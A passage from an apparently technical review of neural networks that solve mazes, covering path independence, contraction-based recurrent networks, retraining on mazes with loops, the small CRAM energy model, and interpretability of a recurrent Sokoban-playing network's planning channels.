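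That advice still works for DT-Net on perfect mazes, because its answers stay correct. But the shrinking changes don't have to reach zero, and the later measurements show that they usually don't. A network only has to reach, and stay in, the set of states that the readout turns into the right picture.

Path independence makes a weaker demand than a fixed point, because the long-run behaviour that all initial states share may be a cycle. Anil and colleagues measure it with an asymptotic alignment score:

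1. Run the network on several inputs from its usual initial state and keep the final states.
2. Run it on each input again, starting from the final state of a different input.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the two final states for each input, and average the results.

A score of 1 means the states point in the same direction. The procedure is much the same as the swap by Bansal and colleagues, but it compares latent states instead of answers.

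On 13×13 mazes, Anil and colleagues' network trained with eight iterations scored 0.32, and the one trained with 32 scored 1.00. They then used an optimiser to search for initial states that would make each network fail. The eight-iteration network's accuracy fell to zero, while the other network still solved every maze. This is a much harder test of recovery than a swap, because the optimiser looks for the most damaging state it can find.

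Anil and colleagues also found cycles in a maze network that was highly path independent. Ordinary iteration and Broyden's method led it to different cycles, but its accuracy was 99.98% with one and 99.97% with the other. The cycles from ordinary iteration were small, with residuals of about 0.9% of the size of the state on 9×9 mazes and 1.5% on 25×25 mazes. Movement this small barely changes the direction of the state, so the alignment score can be close to 1 even though the state never settles. In their networks for prefix sums, by contrast, low alignment scores and wrong answers came mostly from runs in which the state diverged.

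DT-Net's own alignment score is not known. The swap experiments suggest that the answers of such networks do not depend on the initial state, but their later states might. In the example with a and b, runs that begin with b at 0.2 and at 0.3 end in different cycles but give the same output.

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, broaden the fixed-point account in a similar way. They describe a run as ending in an attractor, which may be a fixed point, a stable region or a bounded set of states that the network keeps revisiting. Success depends on whether the attractor gives the right answer and whether the network can reach it. In these terms, when PI-Net gets a large maze wrong, it has reached an attractor that gives a wrong answer.

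A small residual is therefore not a reliable sign of a correct answer. Huang and colleagues ran networks on Sudoku puzzles from many random initial states and chose the run with the smallest residual. For a network without special training, this method could be less accurate than a majority vote, because some runs had settled on wrong answers. It became more accurate than the vote after they trained the network from random initial states and added noise to its iterations. The same training helped on Maze-Unique, a benchmark of 30×30 mazes with a single route. Random initial states raised accuracy from 44.9% to 68.6%, and adding noise raised it to 82.2%.

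It is also possible to force a network to settle. Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, point out that the networks of Bansal and colleagues have no guarantee of convergence. In 30 such networks trained on prefix sums, the repeated layers could typically enlarge the state, which in some cases can make the numbers overflow on larger problems. Their alternative makes the repeated block a contraction, so that for any two states u and v,

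‖T(u, d) − T(v, d)‖ ≤ K ‖u − v‖, with K < 1.

Each iteration of T brings any two states closer together, so all runs on the same maze converge to the same fixed point. T can't alternate between two states u and v, because swapping them would leave the distance between them unchanged, and a contraction must reduce it. The rule b → 1 − b preserves distances, so it can alternate indefinitely.

To build a contraction, Bear and colleagues rescale the weights that act on the state and replace each skip connection with a weighted average of its input and output. They keep K close to 1 because local layers need many iterations to gather information from distant parts of the problem. Dead-end filling at DT-Net's speed would need 400 iterations to carry the effect of a dead end along a 1,000-cell corridor. With K = 0.99, the state would by then have covered at least 98% of its initial distance to the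 fixed point, so the distant dead end could change the result very little.

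## Retraining on mazes with loops

DT-Net and PI-Net were trained only on mazes without loops, so their failures on loops might come from the training mazes rather than the networks' design. Knutson and colleagues tested this by training new networks from scratch on mazes with different amounts of percolation. Networks trained on mazes with even a few loops scored much higher on average, but they were worse at solving mazes larger than those in training.

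### Three networks and six training sets

The experiment compared DT-Net, IT-Net and FF-Net. DT-Net kept its progressive loss with α = 0.01. The researchers built IT-Net, a simpler implicit network, to replace PI-Net, whose published code was too hard to adapt for training. FF-Net is an ordinary convolutional network with 30 layers, each with its own weights. It can't run longer on a larger maze, so it serves as a baseline for what a network can do without repeating a block.

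| Network | How it runs | Weights | Layers that would give this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DT-Net | Repeats a block | 0.78 million | 5 per iteration |
| IT-Net | Repeats a block until it reaches a fixed point | 1.37 million | 9 per iteration |
| FF-Net | Runs once | 8.89 million | 64 in total |

The last column is inferred from the weight counts. IT-Net has as many weights as DT-Net would have with four more 128-channel layers. If those layers are in the repeated block, a signal travels four and a half cells per iteration, compared with two and a half in DT-Net. FF-Net's count fits 60 128-channel layers plus DT-Net's first layer and readout, so each of its "30 layers" is probably a pair of layers. If so, its output pixels can depend on input up to 64 pixels away, the full width of a 29×29 maze, but a signal can follow a winding corridor for only 32 cells.

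IT-Net ran for at most 100 iterations in training and stopped earlier if its state had nearly settled. Training approximated the gradients with Jacobian-free backpropagation, which saves computation by replacing the inverse (I − ∂T/∂u)⁻¹ in the exact formula with the identity matrix, leaving only ∂T/∂w. The trained network settled as reliably as PI-Net, reaching a fixed point on all 600 perfect mazes in the test of late iterations.

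According to the appendix by Knutson and colleagues, each training run drew on 100,000 mazes of 9×9 cells, 90,000 for training and 10,000 for validation, and passed through them 100 times. The runs differed in the percolation p of the mazes. The earlier formula gives the share of training mazes with loops:

| Training p | Mazes with at least one loop | Number among 90,000 | Average loops per maze |
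|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | about 1,400 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 15% | about 13,400 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 81% | about 73,300 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | all but one or two | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100% | all | 15.8 |

The two ends of this table represent very different tasks. At p = 0.01, most of the mazes are still perfect, and 93% of the others have exactly one loop. At p = 0.99, 85% of the mazes have no walls left between rooms.

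The rule for choosing the start cell may also have differed between training sets. At p = 0.99, at most about 4% of 9×9 mazes contain a dead end, so the researchers either allowed starts outside dead ends or threw away nearly every maze they generated, and they do not report which. If the rule did change with p, some of the differences between networks may come from the starts rather than the loops.

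The researchers generated 1,000 new test mazes for each combination of size and percolation, with sizes up to about 30×30, which keeps the sampling error within about three percentage points per combination. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. Training took about 10 GPU hours per network and 180 hours in total, with one run for each of the 18 combinations of design and training set. Bansal and colleagues had found large differences between runs of the same design, so a small gap between two of these networks is weak evidence that one design or training set is better.

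### The jump between 0 and 0.01

Raising the training percolation from 0 to 0.01 greatly increased overall accuracy, the average over test mazes of every size and percolation. Knutson and colleagues show the accuracies as colours on a grid and print no values. They call the increase dramatic and find it surprising for so small a change in percolation. They say that DT-Net gained the most.

Some increase was bound to happen because most of the test mazes had loops, and adding loops to the training mazes made them more similar to the test mazes. The change to the training data was also larger than p suggests. At p = 0.01, a network trains on about 13,400 different mazes with loops and processes them a total of 1.3 million times over 100 passes. A network that filled dead ends would lose points on nearly all of these mazes.

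DT-Net may have gained more than IT-Net because it had more room to improve. If it fills dead ends when trained without loops, it would solve no mazes with loops before retraining, whereas IT-Net already solved some. In two example mazes with loops, IT-Net chose one side of the loop. The first time, it found a shortest route that differed from the stored solution but had the same length. In the other maze, it drew a valid route that was longer than necessary. The caption gives the lengths as 11 and 8, but two routes between the same cells of a square grid always differ by an even number of steps, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

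When trained at higher percolation, DT-Net and IT-Net had nearly the same overall accuracy, despite their different designs and training methods. The researchers conclude that the variety of the training mazes matters more than the choice of network. This is reasonable for these two networks, but they are closely related, and one run of each is little evidence for a general rule.

### Worse results on larger mazes

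The DT-Net trained at p = 0 solved the larger perfect mazes without error, as the published version did. As the training percolation rose, DT-Net and IT-Net became more accurate overall but worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. The researchers looked for a pattern in which maze sizes and percolations each network could solve, and found only that accuracy fell as the test mazes became less like the training mazes.

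Part of this decline may have nothing to do with size itself. At a fixed p, larger mazes have more loops, so a network that sometimes mishandles a loop will fail on them more often. Suppose it goes wrong on 5% of loops, wherever they are. At p = 0.1, it would solve

(1 − 0.05 × 0.1)^((k − 1)²)

of the mazes on a k×k lattice, which is 92% at 9×9, 67% at 19×19 and 37% at 29×29. The network would be equally good at each loop in all three sizes, yet its accuracy would drop as if it could not extrapolate.

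Tests on perfect mazes avoid this problem. If a network trained with loops fails on large perfect mazes that the original DT-Net solves, it lacks an ability it could have learned. The test grid includes perfect mazes, but the researchers do not separately discuss how the networks trained with loops perform on them.

Ties between equally short routes are another source of error. In the smallest possible ring, which has four rooms, a route between opposite corners can take either side, but the training target shows only one. If nothing in the picture indicates which, the pixel-by-pixel loss is lowest when the network gives each side a probability of 50%, and rounding these scores may leave both sides white, or neither. Ties are common at high percolation. A 5×5 lattice without walls, for example, has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners. A network could therefore compute distances correctly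 and still give a wrong answer, more often in large mazes because they contain more ties.

High percolation also makes the training routes short. Without walls between rooms, no shortest route in a 9×9 maze has more than 16 steps, compared with up to 48 in a perfect maze. Training on such mazes does little to make a network learn to carry information along a winding corridor, which a large perfect maze requires. The eight-iteration network of Anil and colleagues may have done worse on larger mazes for a similar reason. At p = 0.01, however, most training mazes are still perfect and have long routes, so short routes can't explain a loss of extrapolation there.

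### The thesis and the paper

The first version of the paper by Knutson and colleagues, from October 2024, covered only networks that others had trained. In the abstract of his April 2025 thesis at the Colorado School of Mines, *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*, Knutson reports that adding loops to relatively few training mazes dramatically increases overall generalization. He takes this as a sign that the network has switched to another algorithm. The revised paper from July 2025 has a more pessimistic summary. In the abstract for Knutson's January 2026 conference talk, he and his colleagues state that more diverse training data fixes some failures but "does not improve extrapolation performance overall".

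A network can have a higher average accuracy than dead-end filling over a grid of mazes and still generalize worse to larger sizes, because the average combines results from all sizes and percolation values. For example, a grid might have three sizes, 9×9, 19×19 and 29×29, and ten percolation values from 0 to 0.9. Exact dead-end filling solves all the perfect mazes (p = 0), about a fifth of the 9×9 mazes at p = 0.1, and almost nothing else, so it averages 11%. A network that solved every 9×9 maze at any percolation, half of the 19×19 mazes and none of the 29×29 mazes would average 50%, although it would fail on all the 29×29 perfect mazes that dead-end filling solves.

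These numbers are only an illustration, but the actual grid had the same structure. Most of it consisted of mazes with loops, where dead-end filling scores zero, so any skill with loops would raise the average a lot. On perfect mazes, the original DT-Net already scored 100% up to the largest sizes, so retraining could only leave its extrapolation unchanged or make it worse.

A network can also raise the average with a skill that has little to do with mazes. When most walls are open, a staircase of cells from start to goal is often a shortest route, and a network can draw one without following any corridors. Accuracy on mazes with a few loops and many dead ends would be a more useful measure of progress, but neither summary reports it separately.

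### A new algorithm or patterns tied to maze size

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the networks may have switched to a different class of algorithms, and that the networks would be following the new algorithm only approximately. The researchers could not identify this algorithm.

The retrained network must treat loops differently. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) points out that choosing one side of a ring requires distances to the goal, so a network that solves mazes with loops must use some information that dead-end filling does not. The result at p = 0.01 also suggests that this information is useful beyond the training examples. Almost every loop in that training set was the only one in its maze, but the gain was measured as an average over test mazes that mostly had several.

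The decline with size suggests that the networks had not learned flooding and backtracing. Those methods use the same steps at every size, so a network that had learned them should have solved large mazes given enough iterations. The networks may instead have learned to judge loops by features that are reliable only in small mazes. No loop in a 9×9 maze can be longer than 48 cells, so its shorter side never has more than 24 steps. A network could learn to compare sides up to that length without being able to compare longer ones. This would not be memorisation, because it would work on any new 9×9 maze.

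Too few iterations could produce the same decline. Flooding and backtracing can take longer than filling, so a run long enough for the original DT-Net to fill a 29×29 maze may have been too short for the slower method. The number of iterations in these tests is not stated.

The measured agreement with dead-end filling could help decide between these explanations. Knutson and colleagues compared the algorithm with all three retrained designs, but published the agreement as another grid of colours, without values. They write only that the answers of the networks trained on loops were less consistent in form and hard to match with any algorithm. The 98.8% agreement of the published DT-Net does not apply to the new networks.

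Low agreement with dead-end filling would reveal little by itself, because dead-end filling never gives a correct answer on a maze with a loop. At p = 0.1, about 19% of 9×9 mazes have no loops. A network that solves 90% of all the mazes at that setting must solve at least 71% by leaving out part of a loop, so it can agree with dead-end filling on at most 29%. The mazes it gets wrong are more informative. If it kept whole loops in those, it would probably still be filling dead ends and have added an unreliable way to choose between the sides of a loop. The inconsistent answers the researchers describe fit this explanation less well.

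A mixture of the two explanations seems most likely for the network trained at p = 0.01. Filling still gives the right answer on 85% of its training mazes, and it removes the blind branches in the rest. The simplest change would be to keep filling and add a comparison of the two sides of a ring, accurate up to the lengths that occur in training. One could test this with two sets of large mazes, where each maze has a single ring on the route. The first set would have short rings and long corridors, and the second would have rings longer than 48 cells. A mixed network should solve only the first set, while a network that had learned flooding should solve both.

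The researchers describe the jump in accuracy as occurring in all three networks, though it was largest in DT-Net. FF-Net has no block to repeat, so to the extent that it improved, better accuracy on mazes with loops does not require a switch between iterative algorithms.

The task itself does not force a network to choose between handling loops and solving larger mazes. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) describes a local rule that sends a front outward from the goal and then traces the route from the start, much like flooding and backtracing. It found a shortest route in all 1,000 test mazes of Maze-Hard, a benchmark of 30×30 mazes in which loops allow many routes. The same rule solved 100 perfect mazes at each of three larger sizes, up to 240 cells per side, but perfect mazes have no loops, so the experiment did not test loops and larger sizes together. The designers also built the front into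 the rule, and training determined only where the front starts and how to break ties.

Learned local rules can handle many loops if they are trained on mazes of the same size as the ones they will be tested on. In *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), a neural cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all update by the same learned rule) found a shortest route in 94% of 30×30 benchmark mazes. Without further training, it reached 99% on mazes from a different generator. Those mazes were also 30×30, so the result shows generalization to a new layout but doesn't test larger sizes.

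## An 18-weight model that fills dead ends, and what it needs for loops

All the evidence that DT-Net fills dead ends comes from its outputs, but a much smaller model contains the rule in its weights. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, a November 2026 preprint by Benjamin Hoover, Hugh Blayney and James Whittington of the company Prefrontal, presents this model, CRAM, which solves loop-free mazes with 18 learned weights. The preprint is new and its results come from the model's makers, but anyone can check by hand that weights of this kind fill dead ends.

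CRAM assigns a number, called an energy, to every possible answer. It starts from some answer and changes one cell at a time, lowering the energy each time, until no single change would lower it further. Hopfield and Tank described energies of this form in the 1980s and chose the weights by hand, while CRAM learns them from solved examples.

### A cost for each cell and a saving for each neighbour

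Call an open cell "on" if the current answer includes it in the route and "off" if it does not. Walls are always off, and the start and goal are always on. The simplest energy that fills dead ends needs only two numbers. Each on cell costs c, and each pair of on cells that share a side saves a. If N cells are on besides the start and goal, and P pairs of on cells share a side, the energy is

E = cN − aP.

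Turning off a cell with n on neighbours saves its cost c but gives up n savings of a, so the energy changes by an − c. A dead end has at most one on neighbour, and a cell in the middle of a corridor has two. The dead end should turn off and the corridor cell should stay on, so a − c must be negative and 2a − c must be positive:

a < c < 2a.

With a = 2 and c = 3, for example, the model makes these choices:

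| On neighbours | Change in energy if the cell turns off | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | off |
| 1 | −1 | off |
| 2 | +1 | on |
| 3 | +3 | on |
| 4 | +5 | on |

This is the test in dead-end filling, which closes a cell with fewer than two open neighbours.

### From two numbers to 18 weights

CRAM's actual energy also includes diagonal neighbours, so each cell interacts with the whole 3×3 block around it. The total of 18 weights fits this structure. Each cell can be on or off, so a pair of cells has four possible states, each with its own weight in the energy. There are four kinds of pair (horizontal, vertical and two diagonal), which makes 16 weights. The other two are for a single cell being on and being off.

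These 18 weights reduce to five numbers, at least away from the edge of the grid, because whether a cell turns on depends only on the difference in energy between its on and off states. One number gives that difference when no neighbour is on, and the other four give how much an on neighbour changes it for each kind of pair. Arranged as a 3×3 table, the numbers look like one filter of a convolutional network. Opposite entries are equal because the two cells of a pair share the same weights.

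To see what the diagonal terms can do, suppose that each on diagonal neighbour adds b to the cost of keeping a cell on. A cell with n side neighbours and k diagonal neighbours on turns off if

c + bk > an.

No cell has more than four diagonal neighbours. If b is positive, the rule always fills dead ends and keeps corridors when a < c and c + 4b < 2a. If b is negative, so that diagonal neighbours count towards keeping a cell, the conditions are a < c − 4|b| and c < 2a. In both cases, |b| must be less than a/4.

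Training probably makes b positive. An open cell beside a straight stretch of the route has one side neighbour and two diagonal neighbours on the route, while a cell within that stretch has no diagonal neighbours on the route, so diagonal neighbours suggest that a cell belongs to a side branch. But this pattern comes from solved mazes. In an untouched maze, a route cell between two junctions can have four open diagonal neighbours, and if b were too large, the model would erase that cell and break the route.

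Hoover and colleagues also set the weights by hand, using only three distinct values, and this version solved every test maze. Three values would be enough for one centre, one side and one diagonal term.

### Learning the rule from finished routes

CRAM learned from 1,000 mazes of Maze-Unique, which Huang and colleagues derived from Maze-Hard to remove the ambiguity of several equally short routes.

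The training method, pseudolikelihood, looks only at finished answers. For each open cell, it takes the correct states of all other cells as given and asks how likely the model is to choose the correct state for this one. In the two-number version, a cell with n on neighbours is on with probability

1 / (1 + e^(c − an)).

In the solution of a perfect maze, every cell on the route has two on neighbours. An open cell next to the route has one, because a second would create a loop, and the other open cells have none. Training therefore does three things:

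- It makes 2a − c larger, so that route cells stay on.
- It makes c − a larger, so that cells next to the route turn off.
- It makes c larger, so that the other cells turn off.

Together, the first two push the weights into the range a < c < 2a. Training on solved mazes is therefore enough to produce the rule for filling dead ends, even though no training example shows a half-filled maze.

DT-Net may learn dead-end filling because its progressive loss rewards good answers at early iterations. CRAM also fills dead ends, even though its training never runs the search and so can't reward early answers. This is limited evidence against that explanation, because CRAM's energy has so few local terms that it can express little else, whereas DT-Net can express many procedures.

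The choice of training method made little difference on these mazes. Hoover and colleagues compared twelve methods, some of which run the model and differentiate through its steps, and every one produced a model that solved all the test mazes. One of the twelve was implicit differentiation, the approach behind PI-Net's implicit gradients, but a model trained with it solved less than 1% of hard Sudoku puzzles.

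The final version started with all weights at zero and made 20 updates with 64 mazes each, which is little more than one pass through the training set. This took 132 milliseconds on one GPU, excluding the 0.2 to 0.9 seconds needed to start the software, while the larger models need hours. In the experiments used to choose the training settings, models trained on as few as ten mazes solved at least 99 of 100 held-out mazes.

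### Why the search starts with every open cell on

CRAM begins a maze with every open cell on. At each move, it switches one cell, chosen at random from those whose energy would fall as a result. At first, only dead ends qualify. A cell that has turned off has at most one neighbour that is on. As long as cells only turn off, that number cannot rise, so the cell stays off. The search stops when no cell qualifies, and the result is always the residue, whatever the order of the moves.

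CRAM solved all 1,000 test mazes in each of three training runs and never used more than 290 moves. Each move turns off one cell, so no test maze had more than 290 open cells off the route. The perfect score also implies that none of these mazes had a loop, even away from the route, because dead-end filling would have left the loop in the answer.

The starting point matters because the correct route does not have the lowest energy. In a perfect maze, a connected group of on cells that includes the start, the goal and N others has N + 1 neighbouring pairs, so its energy is

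E = cN − a(N + 1) = (c − a)N − a.

If everything is off except the start and goal, the energy is zero. With a = 2 and c = 3, this empty answer beats any route with more than two cells between its ends. The 3×3 example shows how the search avoids it:

```
A───B───C
    │   │
D───E   F
│   │
G   H───I
```

With the start at A and the goal at I, seven other rooms are on at first.

| Room that turns off | Rooms still on, besides A and I | Energy |
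|---|---|---|
| (beginning) | B, C, D, E, F, G, H | 5 |
| F | B, C, D, E, G, H | 4 |
| G | B, C, D, E, H | 3 |
| C | B, D, E, H | 2 |
| D | B, E, H | 1 |
| *E* | *B, H* | *2* |
| *B* | *H* | *1* |
| *H* | *none* | *0* |

The search stops after D because switching off any room of the route would raise the energy from 1 to 2. The rows in italics show what happens if the search crosses this barrier by switching off E. B and H become dead ends, and the rest of the route disappears.

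Hoover and colleagues report that the empty answer had lower energy than the solution in every maze they used for development, so an exact solver such as toulbar2, which looks for the lowest-energy answer, does not find the solution. CRAM's weights define the energy, which determines which answers are stable, but the starting point determines which of these the search reaches.

CRAM would fail at once if it began with nothing on. Turning on a room next to the start would add c to the energy and remove only a, so no move would lower it. For the same reason, a gap of two adjacent cells in the route would never close, so random initial states are risky. Unlike the recurrent networks with recall, CRAM could therefore fail to recover from a swapped state.

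Changing the weights could give the route the lowest energy, but only within a narrow range. The route has lower energy than the empty answer if (c − a)N < a, so for a route with 100 cells between its ends, c − a must be less than 1% of a. Pseudolikelihood makes this condition harder to meet because it increases c − a. It compares the solution only with answers that differ from it in one cell, so the comparison never includes the empty answer.

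### Why the 18 weights fail on Maze-Hard

CRAM solves none of the 1,000 test mazes in Maze-Hard, because dead-end filling leaves their loops in place. No other choice of a and c would help. Making c larger than 2a would break rings, but it would also break every ordinary corridor, including the route.

In the two-number version, the energy is lower for the shorter way around a ring, because a single route with N cells between its ends has energy (c − a)N − a, which increases with N. But to go from the whole ring to one side alone, the search would first have to switch off a cell with two neighbours that are on, which raises the energy. That cell's surroundings don't show whether it is on the longer side. A search that sometimes accepted a rise in energy could break the shorter side of the ring, or the route outside it.

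Maze-Hard is also difficult because only one shortest route counts as correct, the one that breadth-first search finds when it tries neighbours in the order down, left, right, up. Every training maze that Hoover and colleagues set aside for development has at least 512 shortest routes, so a model has to learn this tie-breaking order to match most of the answers exactly.

### A hidden layer that falls off with distance

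To handle loops, Hoover and colleagues gave the model a hidden layer with one number z_i for each open cell i. These numbers settle before the search begins, and they become smaller with each step away from the goal. All cells update at once:

z_i ← (1/m) · (sum of z_j over the open side neighbours j of i, plus 1 if i is the goal).

The model learns m, which must be greater than 4. A cell has at most four neighbours, so if every number is within some distance ε of its final value, the sum is within 4ε of its own, and after division by m the error is at most 4ε/m. Each update therefore multiplies the largest error by at most

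4/m < 1,

and the layer converges to the same values from any starting state. In the terms used for recurrent networks, the update is a contraction. With m = 5, for instance, 100 updates reduce the largest error by a factor of at least four billion.

When every cell starts at zero, the signal spreads one cell per update, so a cell d steps from the goal first becomes positive after d + 1 updates. The longest distance from the goal in the development mazes was 152 steps. This phase resembles flooding, except that each cell stores a shrinking number instead of a step count.

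The numbers do not measure distance exactly. Writing out the updates shows that the final value is

z_i = Σ w_ℓ(i) / m^(ℓ+1), with ℓ = 0, 1, 2, …,

where w_ℓ(i) is the number of walks of ℓ steps from the goal to cell i, including walks that turn back. Longer walks count for less, so the shortest ones usually dominate, but a cell that many routes reach gets a higher value than one equally far away that few routes reach. In an open area, this effect could make a slightly longer way look better than a narrow shortest one. A larger m weakens the effect.

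### From the field to a single route

Each cell then points to one of its neighbours, normally the one with the largest value. The largest neighbouring value is always greater than the cell's own, because the cell's value is the sum of at most four neighbouring values divided by more than four. Following the pointers therefore leads to ever larger values and never returns to the same cell. Every cell connected to the goal has one pointer, so the pointers form a tree with the goal at its root.

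For the 3×3 example with the wall between G and H open and the goal at I, m = 5 gives these values:

| Room | Steps to the goal | Value | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (goal) | 0 | 0.2092 | |
| H | 1 | 0.0459 | I |
| E | 2 | 0.0105 | H |
| G | 2 | 0.0100 | H |
| D | 3 | 0.0041 | E |
| B | 3 | 0.0023 | E |
| C | 4 | 0.0005 | B |
| A (start) | 4 | 0.0005 | B |
| F | 5 | 0.0001 | C |

The ring E-D-G-H has four openings, but no pointer crosses the one between D and G, so D and G are dead ends in the tree of pointers. F is also a dead end. Removing these three and then C leaves A-B-E-H-I. D and B are both three steps from the goal, but D has almost twice B's value because two shortest routes reach it.

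CRAM does not literally delete the unused openings. It makes it cheaper for two cells to be on together if a pointer joins them. In a simplified version, each such link saves an extra amount l. A ring cell that is a dead end of the tree has two on neighbours but only one link, while a route cell has two of each. The rule removes the first and keeps the second if

2a + l < c < 2a + 2l.

The actual model uses graded links. The weight of the link from cell i to cell j is

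α_ij = e^(β_ij) z_j / Σ_k e^(β_ik) z_k,

where k runs over the cell itself and its open side neighbours. Each β depends only on direction, which lets the model learn the tie-breaking order. Five further weights, κ, set how much the links count in each direction. Together with m, these five β and five κ make 11 new weights, and the total is 29.

The search again starts with every open cell on, but now all cells change gradually and at the same time. It is similar in structure to Pullen's collision solver, which also uses a flood to break loops and then fills the resulting dead ends.

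### 999 of 1,000 mazes

Training the extended model takes about half a minute. Hoover and colleagues trained it three times, and each time it matched the labelled route exactly in 999 of the 1,000 Maze-Hard test mazes. All three runs failed on the same maze, where a six-cell dead end stayed on. These cells lie along the border, next to the route, and keep one another on through the ordinary 3×3 pair costs. The links do not affect those costs, so a cell that is a dead end in the tree of pointers can still stay on if enough of its neighbours are on.

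The search settled on this wrong answer and stopped. CRAM never stopped at a wrong answer on Maze-Unique, so its stopping rule is less reliable on mazes with loops than it was there.

All these mazes are 30×30, and the hidden layer might fail on much larger ones. In a long corridor with m = 5, the value falls by a factor of about 4.8 per step. After 152 steps it is around 10⁻¹⁰⁴, and after about 470 steps it is too small for a standard 64-bit number. A version for very long routes would have to store logarithms or rescale the values, but plain dead-end filling does not have this limit.

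The repair also depends heavily on what its designers knew about the task, since they placed the source of the signal at the goal and chose how the links would use it. When they let the model learn a separate input for each type of cell instead, it solved none of 300 development mazes across three runs. When they replaced the normalised link weights with a separate gate for each pair of cells, it solved none of 100. Training adjusted a distance-based method that was already in the design, so the result does not show that a general network would discover such a method.

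### What a high score on these mazes means

The larger recurrent models (often called looped models) tested on these benchmarks have millions of weights. The table compares CRAM with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) and Huang and colleagues' Equilibrium Reasoner (EqR).

| Model | Weights | Maze-Unique, Huang and colleagues | Maze-Unique, Hoover and colleagues | Maze-Hard |
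|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 0.3% | 40.3% | 74.5% |
| TRM | 6.8 million | 44.9% | 96.4% | 85.3% |
| EqR | not given | 93.0% | 65.3% | not given |
| CRAM | 18 | not tested | 100% | 0% |
| CRAM with hidden layer | 29 | not tested | not given | 99.9% |

The two sets of Maze-Unique scores differ too much for either to be a fixed property of the models. Hoover and colleagues trained HRM and TRM with settings published for Maze-Hard, and their scores in the table come from one run per maze, which each model could end early. EqR normally combines many runs from different starting states, which probably explains much of its lower score in the table. Three other models have published Maze-Hard scores between 87.0% and 89.2%.

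Maze-Hard scores also depend on the marking standard. The scores in the table count only exact matches with the labelled route. The local rule in *The Lagrangian Brain* got its perfect score under a looser standard that accepts any shortest route.

The scores also don't compare general learning ability. CRAM has built-in information about which cells are neighbours, uses the same costs everywhere and starts from a state that suits the task. The larger models get less of this help. Repetition seems to matter more than size, though. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary networks with 4, 16 or 64 separate layers solved no Maze-Unique mazes.

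Hoover and colleagues conclude that a high score on Maze-Unique shows only that a model has learned a few rules about pairs of cells, since three hand-set values achieve a perfect score. It does not show that the model can handle harder reasoning tasks. Maze-Hard also requires the model to work out something the picture does not directly show, such as each cell's distance to the goal. They consider learning such hidden quantities without knowing the task in advance an open problem.

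## Other algorithms found in recurrent networks that solve grids

CRAM can handle loops only because its designers built in a signal that weakens with distance from the goal. A recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban learned to choose between routes without such a built-in signal. It extends routes from both ends instead of erasing dead ends. Researchers at FAR AI, where the earlier maze experiment took place, have traced much of the network's method to particular channels and weights.

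### A network that pushes boxes

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes across a grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The FAR AI network trained on 10×10 levels with four boxes, without example solutions. It lost 0.1 points for each step, earned 1 point for placing a box on a target, and earned 10 for finishing a level. Reinforcement learning adjusted the network's weights over two billion steps to raise its score.

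The network's design, DRC, has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each. It runs all three layers three times before every move and, like the maze solvers with recall, receives the image each time. Its latent state carries over from one move to the next, so it can keep planning while it plays. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the player often paces in circles at the start of a level. Pacing lowers the score, but it gives the network more iterations, and the plan becomes longer and better during those steps.

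### How the network stores and builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* identifies 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. Thirty of them each represent movement in one direction, 20 for boxes and ten for the player, and the other 29 combine several directions. A high value in a box-right channel at some square means that a box on that square will go right. For a box that has to move two squares down and two squares right, the plan looks like this, with an arrow for each high value and T for the target:

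```
↓ · ·
↓ · ·
→ → T
```

Some channels hold moves due within about ten steps, and others hold moves due 10 to 50 steps ahead. One square can therefore store both an early push to the right and a later push down for another box.

The network builds the plan as follows:

1. Weights that read the image raise the path channels on a few squares beside each box and target. This creates short pieces of path that lead away from the boxes and towards the targets.
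2. Extension weights lengthen each piece by one square per layer, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Weaker weights start turns. Because they are weaker, a path usually continues straight ahead until something blocks it.
4. Negative values at walls, boxes and targets stop the extension.
5. If two directions compete on the same square, each lowers the other's value until only the stronger one is left.

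The extension weights also let the network back out of a path that fails. In simplified form, let v(x) be the value of a box-right channel at square x, and let x − 1 and x + 1 be the squares to its left and right. Each layer adds

w_f · v(x − 1) + w_b · v(x + 1)

to v(x), where both weights are positive. The term with w_b grows a path backwards from a target on the right. If the path hits a wall at its left end, the value there becomes negative, and the term with w_f carries that negative value back along the path towards the target.

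The researchers followed this process on a 20×20 level. A path growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. It went straight, turned at a wall, and ran into another wall. A strong negative value appeared there and spread back along the path, which weakened the straight option at the junction until the turn replaced it. The new path then met the one growing from the box.

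### Evidence from interventions

In one experiment, researchers set the path channels' previous values to zero at each step and let the network recompute them from the current image. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. The number of channels explains only part of the gap, because zeroing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

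The researchers also edited the channels to make the player take a different move. Editing the box and player channels together worked in 88.1% of cases. Editing the player channels alone, which matter only when the player is not pushing a box, worked in only 53.2%. Editing the channels that hold just the next move worked about 99% of the time, but this is weak evidence about planning.

To test the backtracking, the researchers changed the negative values at the wall in the 20×20 level to positive ones. The path no longer retreated, and the finished plan ran straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a planned square next to a negative one lost more than half its value. This change prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, so the evidence for backtracking is much stronger for distant moves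 than for imminent ones. The researchers suggest that short-term channels also use negative values to choose between paths and to avoid getting boxes stuck.

On a level with two equally good paths, the network normally settled on one within a few steps. When the researchers removed the weights that connect the box-down and box-right channels, both paths stayed active.

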